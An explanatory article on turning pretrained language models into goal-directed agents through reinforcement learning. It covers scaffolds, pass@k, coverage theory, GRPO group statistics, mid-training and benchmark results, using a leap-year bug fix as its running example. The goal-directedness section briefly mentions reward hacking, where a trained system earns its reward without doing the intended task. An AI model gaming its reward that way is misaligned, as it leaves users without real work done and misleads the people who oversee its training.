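# Training pretrained language models into goal-directed agents with reinforcement learning

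## What it means to train a language model into an agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On its own, it only continues text. An agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it takes an action, receives the result, and acts again until the task ends. Since about 2024, AI companies have turned language models into agents largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that behaviour that led to high scores becomes more likely.

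Fixing a small bug illustrates what changes at each stage. A code repository holds the files that make up a program, including tests, which are short programs that check whether the main code works. Suppose one test fails because a function that converts dates returns the wrong day in leap years. The task is to find and fix the fault without breaking anything else.

### From predicting text to answering requests

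The first stage is pretraining. The training procedure shows the model a passage, compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next, and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) to give that token a higher probability. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports that the training text for the company's model Claude Opus 5 came to more than 10 trillion tokens, including material from later reinforcement learning. Pretraining produces the base model.

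A base model's training text includes many bug reports, patches and arguments about failing tests, so its predictions carry a lot of information about how programs break. But given the error message from the leap-year test, the model may well continue with a second error message, or with a forum post by someone who has the same trouble, because both are plausible continuations. *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, which the Berkeley reinforcement learning researcher Sergey Levine wrote shortly after ChatGPT appeared, argues that nothing in the training objective rewards success at the task itself. In Levine's example, a conventional language model given a mathematics problem assigns the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one only because people typed wrong answers less often.

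Instruction tuning narrows the gap by fine-tuning the base model on pairs of requests and good responses, so that it answers requests instead of merely extending them. Most developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the first model is trained using that prediction as its score. Given the error message, a model at this stage will explain the likely cause and write a patch. However, it has not opened the repository or run the test, so the user has to find out whether the patch works.

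### The loop, and training inside it

To act, the model needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is an ordinary program that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and action loop. For the leap-year bug, the scaffold first gives the model a prompt that describes the job and lists tools for running commands, reading files and editing files. The model outputs a command to run the test. The scaffold executes the command and adds the error message to the text. The model continues from this longer text and requests the file named in the error, then outputs an edit. The test still fails, but on a different date, so the model makes a second edit and runs all the tests. The whole sequence from first prompt to final result is one attempt, also called a rollout, trajectory or episode. The environment consists of the repository, the machine that holds it and the rules for resetting both.

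Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is a number that scores each attempt, and a verifier, which computes the reward. Here the verifier can be the tests, with a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Developers usually begin with an imitation stage, supervised fine-tuning on recorded attempts, so that by the time reinforcement learning starts, the model already produces well-formed commands and tends to read a file before changing it. The model might then attempt the same bug sixteen times and pass the tests in five of those attempts. A policy-gradient method makes the actions in those five more likely and the actions in the other eleven less likely, and training moves on to the next bug.

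If all sixteen attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), a newsletter article for general readers, explains that the method requires the model to succeed some of the time. Training therefore depends heavily on how much probability the base model already assigns to successful attempts, which is usually called coverage.

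### One step against many

Reinforcement learning alone does not make a language model an agent, since RLHF is reinforcement learning too. The difference lies in what the reward is for. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over five hundred works, describes this difference using the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a situation where actions lead from one state to another and earn rewards. When training rewards a single reply, the process has only one step, because the prompt is the only state and the reply ends the episode. An agent's process has many steps, and the agent never sees the whole state, which makes it a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

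| Element | Rewarding one reply | Rewarding an agent | The leap-year bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | s₀, the prompt | sₜ, the full condition of the environment at step t | Every file, setting and running process |
| Observation | The whole prompt | oₜ = O(sₜ), the part of the state that the agent sees | Output of the latest command |
| Action | a, a text reply | aₜ, either text or an operation on the environment | A line of reasoning, an edit, a test run |
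| Transition | The reply ends the episode, with certainty | P, the probability of each next state sₜ₊₁ given sₜ and aₜ | An edit changes a file; a test run produces a log |
| Reward | r(a), one number | R(sₜ, aₜ), for finishing and sometimes for progress | 1 if all tests pass at the end |
| Horizon | T = 1 | T greater than 1 | Number of actions before the attempt ends |

The policy, written π, is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, and θ stands for its weights. Training searches for weights that raise an objective J. For single replies the objective is

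J(θ) = E[ r(a) ]

where E means the average over replies that the policy would produce. For an agent it is

J(θ) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

with the sum running to the last action and the average taken over whole attempts. The symbol γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for the final action, a repair in ten actions is worth about 0.91 and a repair in twenty about 0.83. As γ approaches 1 the difference disappears, and J becomes simply the share of attempts that succeed.

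The formula credits the attempt as a whole and doesn't identify the action that mattered. If the agent opened the right file at step 3 and the tests passed at step 20, the training has to connect the two, and it may also reinforce fourteen useless steps in between. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment, and it is barely a problem when the reply is the only step. Designers can make this easier by adding rewards for partial progress, which Zhang and colleagues include as a separate term in their reward function. However, the designer could get each of these rewards wrong.

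Agent training differs from one-step training in that the environment responds in the middle of the attempt. In the survey's notation, the agent acts on the current observation, but a model that saw only the output of its latest command would soon start repeating itself. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of training, treats the entire history of tokens as the state and each new token as an action, which is closer to what a language model computes. The number of steps therefore depends on the definition used. A model that writes five thousand tokens of reasoning and then one answer has taken a single step by the survey's count and thousands by *LMRL Gym*'s. Automatic checking doesn't distinguish agent training either, since Zhang and colleagues place rule-based verifiers for single answers on the one-step side.

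### Goal-directed behaviour and how to count success

A system is goal-directed, in the behavioural sense, if it picks actions for their effect on some result and adjusts when they fail. This does not imply that it has desires or awareness. Goal-directedness comes in degrees. A chat model that writes one patch and stops shows little of it, while an agent that tests its patch, finds that it fails and tries a different edit shows more.

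One way to test whether a model is goal-directed is to change the rewarded result and see whether the behaviour follows. Levine describes an experiment of this kind with a model that asks questions about a hidden picture in order to guess which picture it is. Levine's group trained three versions on the same data. One earned reward for questions that led to the right picture, another also lost reward for questions that drew a yes or no, and the third lost reward for any question that drew an uninformative reply. Since the replies came from another speaker, the model had to learn to ask questions that would have the right effect on that speaker. A trained system may still pursue a result that its designer did not intend. This usually happens through reward hacking, in which the system earns the reward without doing what the designer intended.

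The same model can fix the leap-year bug on one attempt and miss it on the next, so researchers usually measure success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on a reverse-engineering benchmark, where the model works out the logic of a compiled program without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

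The second pair is more instructive. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 55.9% would rise to about 96% within four attempts. Sol's rate stayed far below that, so its failures must have clustered on tasks that it almost never solves. Training can raise a model's score by making it succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve (sharpening) or by enabling it to solve new ones (expansion), and a single-attempt success rate doesn't show which of these happened.

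### How the method developed

Text games were an early testing ground. The player reads a description of a place and types a command, which is difficult because so many commands are possible. *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands. *Language Agents* (Yao, 2024), a Princeton doctoral thesis, traces this line of work back to CALM, in which a language model proposes plausible commands for the current situation. Work on language models fine-tuned for text games continued through 2021, but *Zork I* was still unsolved when Yao submitted the thesis. In December 2021 OpenAI applied the idea to the web with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to search and read pages in a text browser before answering a question.

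ReAct, which Yao and collaborators introduced in 2022, interleaved reasoning with action. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as a thought, a tool call, an observation and then the next thought. ReAct worked largely through prompting, without changing the model's weights, which encouraged the hope that a good enough prompt and loop would be sufficient. In April 2023, two popular projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, tested this by repeatedly prompting GPT-4 to write a to-do list and work through it. GPT-4 wrote mostly reasonable lists but carried them out poorly. Understanding AI recounts that it would make a small mistake early on, fail to correct it and grow more confused, and that most people had given up on the projects by the end of the year.

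The article's explanation draws on 2011 work by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell on a neural network that learned a racing game by imitating Ross's play. Ross rarely left the middle of the track, so the recordings held few examples of recovery. Once the network drifted a little, it faced situations it had seen little of, made larger mistakes, and drifted further. Pretraining is also imitation, so small errors can compound in the same way over a long task. This explanation of AutoGPT's troubles is plausible but undemonstrated, since AutoGPT may also have struggled because GPT-4 was a weaker model than its successors.

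Abdulhai and colleagues made the same complaint that year and introduced LMRL Gym, a set of eight tasks for measuring progress. They wrote that standard prompting does not generally produce goal-directed agents. Language models "are not explicitly goal-directed", they argued, because their training optimises them to resemble human text or to please human raters. As evidence, they noted that even the best models of the time rarely asked clarifying questions or took steps that would help several turns later. Five of the tasks were games and puzzles, such as chess, Wordle and mazes. The other three were dialogues, including a car sale in which the seller's best remark may come several turns before the buyer agrees. Another language model played the human partner, which kept the tests cheap, but they acknowledged that it might behave quite unlike a person.

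Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made language models better suited to work as agents. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, produced hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answered. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and a paper on its training, in which software checked the answers to mathematics and programming problems, so no person had to grade them. R1's reasoning grew longer as the training went on. Neither model was mainly an agent in the sense of the table above, but a model that could notice and repair its own mistakes over a long stretch of text worked much better when run in a loop. Coding agents and research tools that could finish long assignments also appeared from the second half of 2024 onwards.

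### Agents in late 2026

The main stages still come in the same order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by post-training. Its review of that training covers reinforcement learning environments for coding and for computer use, where the model operates a graphical desktop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The card's section on data and training does not name an algorithm or give the number of tasks or environments. Such details have to come from academic papers and from developers, such as DeepSeek, that publish their methods.

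The 2023 complaint about clarifying questions no longer describes current systems well. OpenAI reports that Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and, in its coding product Codex, continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply. The complaint may still be right about prompting alone, because Astra has had the kind of training that Abdulhai and colleagues called for. Its base model is also far better than any they could test, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the base model.

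The tasks now take much longer than fixing a leap-year bug. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer work, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task. When a session outgrows the amount of text Astra can take in at once, it can keep notes in Codex and search the earlier material there. Anthropic's November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists the models' uses, including large software migrations and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. The accompanying developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, covers how much effort to spend on a request, which steps need a person's approval, when to report progress, how to use subagents, and what to do when the agent stops before the work is finished.

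## Choosing a base model: why pretraining lets reward training work

People who call this kind of training easy may mean any of four different things: that learning can start at all, that little in the model has to change, that the algorithm is simple, or that the run is cheap. A simple algorithm may still need a very expensive run, and neither the simplicity nor the expense matters if the model never completes a task. The base model mostly determines whether learning can start.

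### The starting probability

Reward training has no success to reinforce when every attempt at the leap-year bug fails. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, scores each attempt relative to the others at the same task, so the model also learns nothing when every attempt succeeds. With GRPO, the model therefore learns about success only from mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures.

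Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and that the trainer runs eight attempts per task. All eight succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Attempts needed per mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 14 |
| 0.02 | 15% | 54 |
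| 0.001 | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | about 10,000 |

The difficulty is mostly at the start, because once some groups are mixed, training raises p, and a higher p produces more mixed groups. Raising p from 2% to 10% makes mixed groups almost four times as common. When p is 0.01%, the trainer needs about ten thousand attempts to get the first useful comparison, which may be practical for short arithmetic answers but not for agents that work for half an hour per attempt.

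On long tasks, p is very sensitive to the quality of the base model. If a repair takes twenty correct decisions in a row and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 0.8 per decision it succeeds in about 1%, and at 0.5 in about one in a million. Real agents can often recover from a wrong step, so these figures are too low, but making each decision modestly more accurate can still be enough to make a task trainable.

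A network with random weights has almost no chance of earning a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the probability that it writes one particular five-token command is 1 in 10²⁵, and that is only the first action. Pretraining provides most of the necessary increase in probability before the model receives its first reward.

### Learning from nothing

Some famous systems did learn from random weights. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, had played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training. Board games are unusually well suited to learning from scratch. The rules limit each turn to a list of legal moves, and when a program plays itself, one side wins every decisive game, so even two random players produce as many wins as losses. A program that tried to repair software at random would rarely succeed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding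 Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, draw the same contrast with AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. They argue that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for reasoning in language, because there are so many possible actions and a random policy would almost never earn a reward.

Shunyu Yao turned this into a general argument in the essay *The Second Half* (2025). Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before training. For decades researchers worked mainly on algorithms. OpenAI then focused on environments, with a collection of games called Gym and later projects that tried to turn the web and the whole computer into a game. Its agents learned to play the video game Dota and control a robotic hand, but they were far from general computer use, and skill in one domain did not transfer to another.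 Yao argues that these agents lacked the priors that language pretraining supplies, and that once those were in place, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

Yao's early system, CALM, used a pretrained language model, GPT-2, but still needed millions of reinforcement learning steps to improve at a single text game, and the skill did not carry over to new games. Yao attributes this to how much games differ from ordinary internet text, and argues that reasoning in words before acting lets an agent overcome the difference. For example, a model that writes "the dungeon is dangerous and I need a weapon" can use what it has read about dungeons. This is a participant's interpretation, and it can't separate the causes, because models, data and algorithms all improved between CALM and the reasoning models of 2024.

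Li and colleagues (2022) made a more controlled comparison in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*. They started a policy from a pretrained language model and fine-tuned it on 20,000 demonstrations in VirtualHome, a simulated household. It succeeded more often than the networks without language pretraining, and its lead was largest on new tasks that combined goals in ways the demonstrations had not. This is evidence that pretraining helps an agent generalise, but the training used imitation without rewards, so the result does not directly show whether rewards can get learning started.

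### What theory adds about coverage

The arithmetic above assumes that the trainer simply samples attempts and waits for a success. A cleverer algorithm might search more actively and manage with a weak base model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examined this possibility by separating two costs: the number of responses that the verifier has to score, and the number that the algorithm has to draw from the model, which stands in for computing time. They measure the base model by its coverage coefficient,

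C = the largest value of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y

where π₀ is the base model and π\* is the best policy, the one that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from π₀. If π\* gives a response probability 0.5 and π₀ gives it 0.0001, C is at least 5,000. Roughly speaking, C is the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one appears by chance.

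An algorithm that seeks out informative responses can keep the number it scores small even when C is huge. But unless an algorithm scores a sizeable share of all possible responses, the number it must draw grows with C, up to a ceiling set by the penalty. The penalty also limits C, which cannot exceed e^(R/β) for rewards with range R, or about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. The proof uses a case with a single good response, to which the base model gives very little probability. The algorithm can search blindly through the possible settings of the policy, which takes time exponential in the number of adjustable parameters, or keep sampling the base model until that response turns up.

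This assumes that the policy is a linear softmax policy, in which training only learns how to weight a fixed set of features. It also assumes that the best policy has this form and that the algorithm can access the model only by sampling from it. Large networks are more flexible, although Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning them is often much like training a linear softmax policy. The lower bound also describes the worst case, so a particular task may still have structure that makes the search shorter.

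Their last result is the most relevant to agents. If an algorithm can explore step by step, and the best policy can generate a response token by token, then coverage of each token replaces coverage of the whole response. For example, if the best policy gives the right choice twice the base model's probability at each of twenty steps, the ratio for the whole sequence is about a million, while the ratio at each step is 2. But the algorithm must be able to return to an intermediate point and try again from there. This is easy with text, but for an agent it requires an environment that the trainer can restore to an earlier state.

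Why should predicting text produce good coverage in the first place? Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a mathematical answer. They define a coverage profile,

Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

where π_D is the distribution that the training text came from, π̂ is the trained model, and y is a response drawn from π_D. This is the share of responses to which the model gives at least N times too little probability, so a low value is good. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, the method of drawing N responses and keeping the best. For reinforcement learning with GRPO they claim less, only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

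Next-token prediction maximises the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to its training texts. Each time the model gives a text 1/N of its true probability, it lowers that sum by log N compared with the true distribution. A model that does this for many texts therefore has a lower total than the true distribution would, and training selects a model with a higher one.

Cross-entropy, the average loss on new text, is the usual measure of pretraining, but it can fail to reflect this progress. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a thousand and does not appear in a hundred training examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives the event probability zero, so its expected loss is infinite even though it covers the other 99.9% of cases well. Conversely, when Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse even as the models'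 divergence from the data distribution kept falling. The checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) with the lowest loss was therefore not always the best one to sample from.

The theorem applies only when the model family can represent the data distribution and the data contain good responses to the task at some reasonable rate. If the data contain nothing resembling a successful repair, the coverage principle provides no guarantee about repairs.

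Pretraining loss can still be a good guide in controlled conditions. Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted how well a model would score after a given amount of reward training. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in reward training. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. But a developer can't compare the losses of base models from different companies in this way, because the losses in each experiment were comparable only because the models had learned from the same kind of data.

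### Rewarding a half-trained model

If reward training depends on coverage, it should begin to work partway through pretraining, once the model succeeds often enough. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested this at Harvard in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026). They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from high-quality mathematical text, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran several kinds of further training on the same problems. One was reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO with 32 attempts per problem and a reward for the correct final answer plus a small reward for the right format. Another was supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, and a third was the standard sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

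The easier test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about a fifth of what a common scaling rule recommends for a model of this size, the checkpoint solved about 2% of the problems in one attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, reinforcement learning alone matched the standard sequence on single attempts, even though it showed the model no worked solutions.

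The formula for mixed groups explains why a 2% success rate can be enough for reward training to work. With 32 attempts per group instead of eight, and problems of equal difficulty, nearly half the groups would contain at least one success. The comparison is only approximate, because Bansal and colleagues measured the 2% with eight worked examples in the prompt, which gave the untrained checkpoint more help than the model had during training.

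The 18% is a favourable result, because the outcome between 4 and 10 billion tokens depended on the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. A companion post on the paper's first version, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the results reported for these early checkpoints are the best of four seeds. At 4 billion tokens, a good and a bad run had nearly identical training rewards. On problems outside the training set, however, the bad run's reward stayed at the level a model can earn for correct formatting alone, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts fell. A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed this failure. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

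Results were weaker on MATH, a set of competition problems. The post reports improvements of 5% to 10% over each checkpoint, but reinforcement learning alone never matched the methods that used worked solutions. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text, was better at MATH both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from the reward training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the original model's pretraining increased the gain substantially, and reinforcement learning then matched supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that relevant data matter more than model size. The added text included more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so it increased coverage of almost exactly the tasks in the test. A developer working in a less well-documented domain may not be able to increase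 coverage so directly.

Running more attempts per problem did not make up for a weak start. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 attempts with 64, on easy problems and on hard ones that the model solved at most 8 times in 64. Both settings ended at similar scores, but five attempts used much less computing power, especially on the hard set. The mixed-group formula may explain why. At p = 0.02, a group of 64 is mixed 73% of the time and a group of five only 10%, but the larger group uses almost thirteen times as much computing power. Small groups spread over many problems therefore produce more mixed groups for the same amount of computing power.

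The experiment also bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning sharpens or expands what a model can do. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning had a sharpening effect, raising single-attempt scores while slightly lowering the chance of a success in 32 attempts. When it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both rose. Bansal and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems had already taught the model approaches it would otherwise have discovered during reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but 32 attempts are too few to detect rare successes reliably. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will usually fail all of 32 and almost never fail all of 1,000, so some of the apparent expansion may be rare successes becoming common. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that, on physics and competition mathematics, reinforcement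 learning rarely solved problems that its base model had answered wrongly in all eight tries.

Fine-tuning also lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning barely changed them. Averaging the two kinds of update at every step preserved those scores. It also gave the best results over 32 attempts of any method that used one solution per problem, but its single-attempt scores were lower.

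### What pretraining has to contain

When a model is pretrained on natural text, it is difficult to know what it has already seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating every training example themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on word problems and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on one of four ranges, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

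On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt scores but never the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts. Training on longer problems that the base model could still solve occasionally, those with 11 to 14 operations, improved the 128-attempt score by up to 42%, and the improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were much too hard did not have this effect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. In their account, studies of well-covered subjects such as standard mathematics found that it sharpened existing abilities, while studies of tasks just beyond the model's reach found new ones.

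A second experiment measured how much exposure to a new setting pretraining must provide for reinforcement learning to extend a skill to it. The models learned arithmetic in one setting, and pretraining showed them only the simplest two-operation problems in another, which had a different vocabulary and situation but the same underlying logic. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings. The skill failed to transfer when the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% it transferred even to problems with twenty operations. This threshold comes from small models in a synthetic world, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for a large model trained on trillions of tokens. More generally, pretraining did not need to contain hard examples from the second setting, as long as it contained enough easy ones.

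A model that can carry out each component of a solution may still be unable to produce a complete one, though. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested three small language models on synthetic tasks. Some checkpoints performed every component reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn the reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the components, they had a few complete successes, and reinforcement learning then improved them considerably. In the leap-year example, a model might be able to read an error message, find a function and correct a date calculation when asked to do each separately, yet never do all three in order.

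Developers can supply missing coverage through mid-training, which is more next-token prediction on a narrower set of data chosen for the later tasks. Under a fixed compute budget, Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems. Spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning and the rest on mid-training gave the best single-attempt scores on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while spending 80% on reinforcement learning gave the largest gains on the hardest problems.

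Agent developers have adopted this stage on a large scale. For the agent model ROME, *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a first round of about 500 billion tokens of code and reasoning data, then a second round that included successful attempts and failures with their corrections. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent with 1.04 trillion parameters, whose developers continued the pretraining of a strong general-purpose model and then applied reinforcement learning. Neither report isolates how much the extra pretraining contributed. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) comes closer, because it compares runs on three agent benchmarks in which only the starting checkpoint differed. Checkpoints from methods that also let the agent learn, without rewards, from the results of its own actions scored higher after reinforcement learning than checkpoints from imitation alone.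 The gap sometimes grew and sometimes narrowed during training, but it never reversed.

### Testing a candidate before training

A developer can measure most of this before paying for a training run. The first step is to take a few hundred tasks from the intended training set, fix the prompt, tools, token limit and sampling settings, and run perhaps 64 attempts at each. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the standard estimate of pass@k is

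pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 64, pass@1 is about 3% and pass@8 is 24%.

How a model's successes are spread across tasks matters more than its average success rate. Suppose two candidate models both succeed in 25% of attempts. The first solves the same quarter of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while the second solves every task a quarter of the time. With eight attempts at a task per group, 90% of the second model's groups mix successes and failures, but none of the first model's do. This makes the second a far better start for reward training, even though both would get the same benchmark score. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend training on tasks that a model usually fails in one attempt but solves in several, and selecting tasks again as the model improves.

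A task with no successes in 64 attempts can still have a p above zero. If p were 4.5%, all 64 attempts would fail about one time in twenty, yet almost a third of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. Qu therefore defines support by whether successes appear within the number of attempts the developer can run. For tasks that stay unsolved, Qu proposes testing the components separately, each from a correct starting point. For the leap-year bug, one test would be to give the model the right file and ask only for the correction.

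| Complete attempts | Separate components | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Some succeed | Mostly succeed | Start reinforcement learning |
| Almost none succeed | Mostly succeed | Add demonstrations of whole tasks, easier versions or rewards for partial progress |
| Almost none succeed | Often fail | Add mid-training data on the missing skills, or choose another model |
| Some succeed | Often fail | Check for guessing, memorised answers or badly chosen components |

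Someone should also read a sample of the successful attempts, since a task with few possible answers will produce lucky passes. For candidates that have already been through supervised fine-tuning, *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that higher current scores do not reliably predict better scores after reinforcement learning, and that pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out data are better predictors. It also recommends checking the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, because checkpoints trained for too long can lose the diversity that GRPO needs.

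The last check is a short trial run from each of the two or three best candidates. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) found that strong scores right after mid-training did not show which model was the best starting point, and that the best model with four passes over the mid-training data ended with a lower score than the best one with two. The trial should use several random seeds and score the model on tasks outside the training set, because the training reward looked good even in the failed runs at Harvard.

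## Building the scaffold and teaching the model to act in it

Developers choose between candidate models by their success rates, which depend on the scaffold as well as the model, so they need a scaffold before testing any of them. A scaffold can be very simple. For software tasks, the scaffold mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line as a tool and by default kills any command that runs for more than 30 seconds. Other scaffolds add tools for reading, searching and editing files, or start more copies of the model to handle parts of the task.

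### The loop, step by step

Most scaffolds run the ReAct cycle of thought, action and observation, and build each new prompt from the task and the record of earlier steps. In the invented example below, an agent tries to fix the leap-year bug using a scaffold with four tools.

| Step | Reasoning | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduce the failure | run the date tests | Day 60 of 2024: expected 29 February, got 1 March |
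| 2 | Find the conversion | read dates.py | The code gives February 28 days in every year |
| 3 | Leap years need 29 | edit: 29 days if the year divides by 4 | File changed |
| 4 | Check the edit | run the date tests | Day 60 of 1900: expected 1 March, got 29 February |
| 5 | 1900 was not a leap year | edit: century years must divide by 400 | File changed |
| 6 | Check everything else | run all tests | 48 passed |
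| 7 | The repair is complete | submit | The attempt ends and the verifier scores it |

Because the model can only produce text, a tool call is text in an agreed format. In step 1 the model might write `{"tool": "run", "command": "pytest tests/test_dates.py"}`. The prompt describes each tool and the fields it needs. The scaffold looks for this format in the output, checks that the tool exists and the fields are complete, and runs the command. If the model leaves out a bracket, a well-built scaffold returns the error as the next result so the model can try again. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, began with a scaffold that picked actions out of ordinary text and later switched to the function-calling format of OpenAI's models.

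The scaffold also needs to limit output length and running time, because a test run can print thousands of lines and a command that waits for input may never finish. An open-source implementation of ReAct that METR tried performed very poorly until METR added these limits.

Every result makes the record longer, and eventually it no longer fits in the model's context, the amount of text the model can take in at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (Micheli and Fleuret, 2021) used a sliding window that always kept the goal and the first observation, plus as many of the other steps as fit. Newer scaffolds often ask the model to summarise the earlier steps and continue from the summary, or have it keep notes in a file. A subagent, another copy of the model with its own context, can read twenty files and return only the name of the relevant one. All of these methods lose information. If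 a summary left out the failure on 1900, the model might later simplify the leap-year rule and bring the bug back.

An attempt ends when the model submits its work or runs out of time, tokens or steps. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) allowed 50 minutes per task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised benchmark of 642 software tasks, and graded whatever the agent had written by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit 78 times, and 65 of those attempts still passed, so the repair was often complete before the model stopped. When they compared scaffolds, the median failed attempt used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful one. Failing agents tend to keep working, and a budget limits the compute they use. Agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, although an agent may be more likely to run a final test when the repair is going well.

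### How far a scaffold gets without training

In March 2024, METR measured how much post-training improved GPT-4's performance as an agent, using 195 tasks, mostly in programming, system administration and question answering. GPT-4's base model, in METR's simplest scaffold and with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. METR reports a gain of 26 percentage points, calculated before rounding the success rates. This is about as much as its best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

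METR then added tools to the scaffold for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Success rose 8 points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. AutoGPT did worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

The base model's 5% is probably too low, since METR spent only a day or two on its prompts. The 8 points may also understate what outsiders could have added, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and left out several obvious techniques. The measurement predates reasoning models, so it shows how much an agent gained from the post-training of 2023 but little about reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

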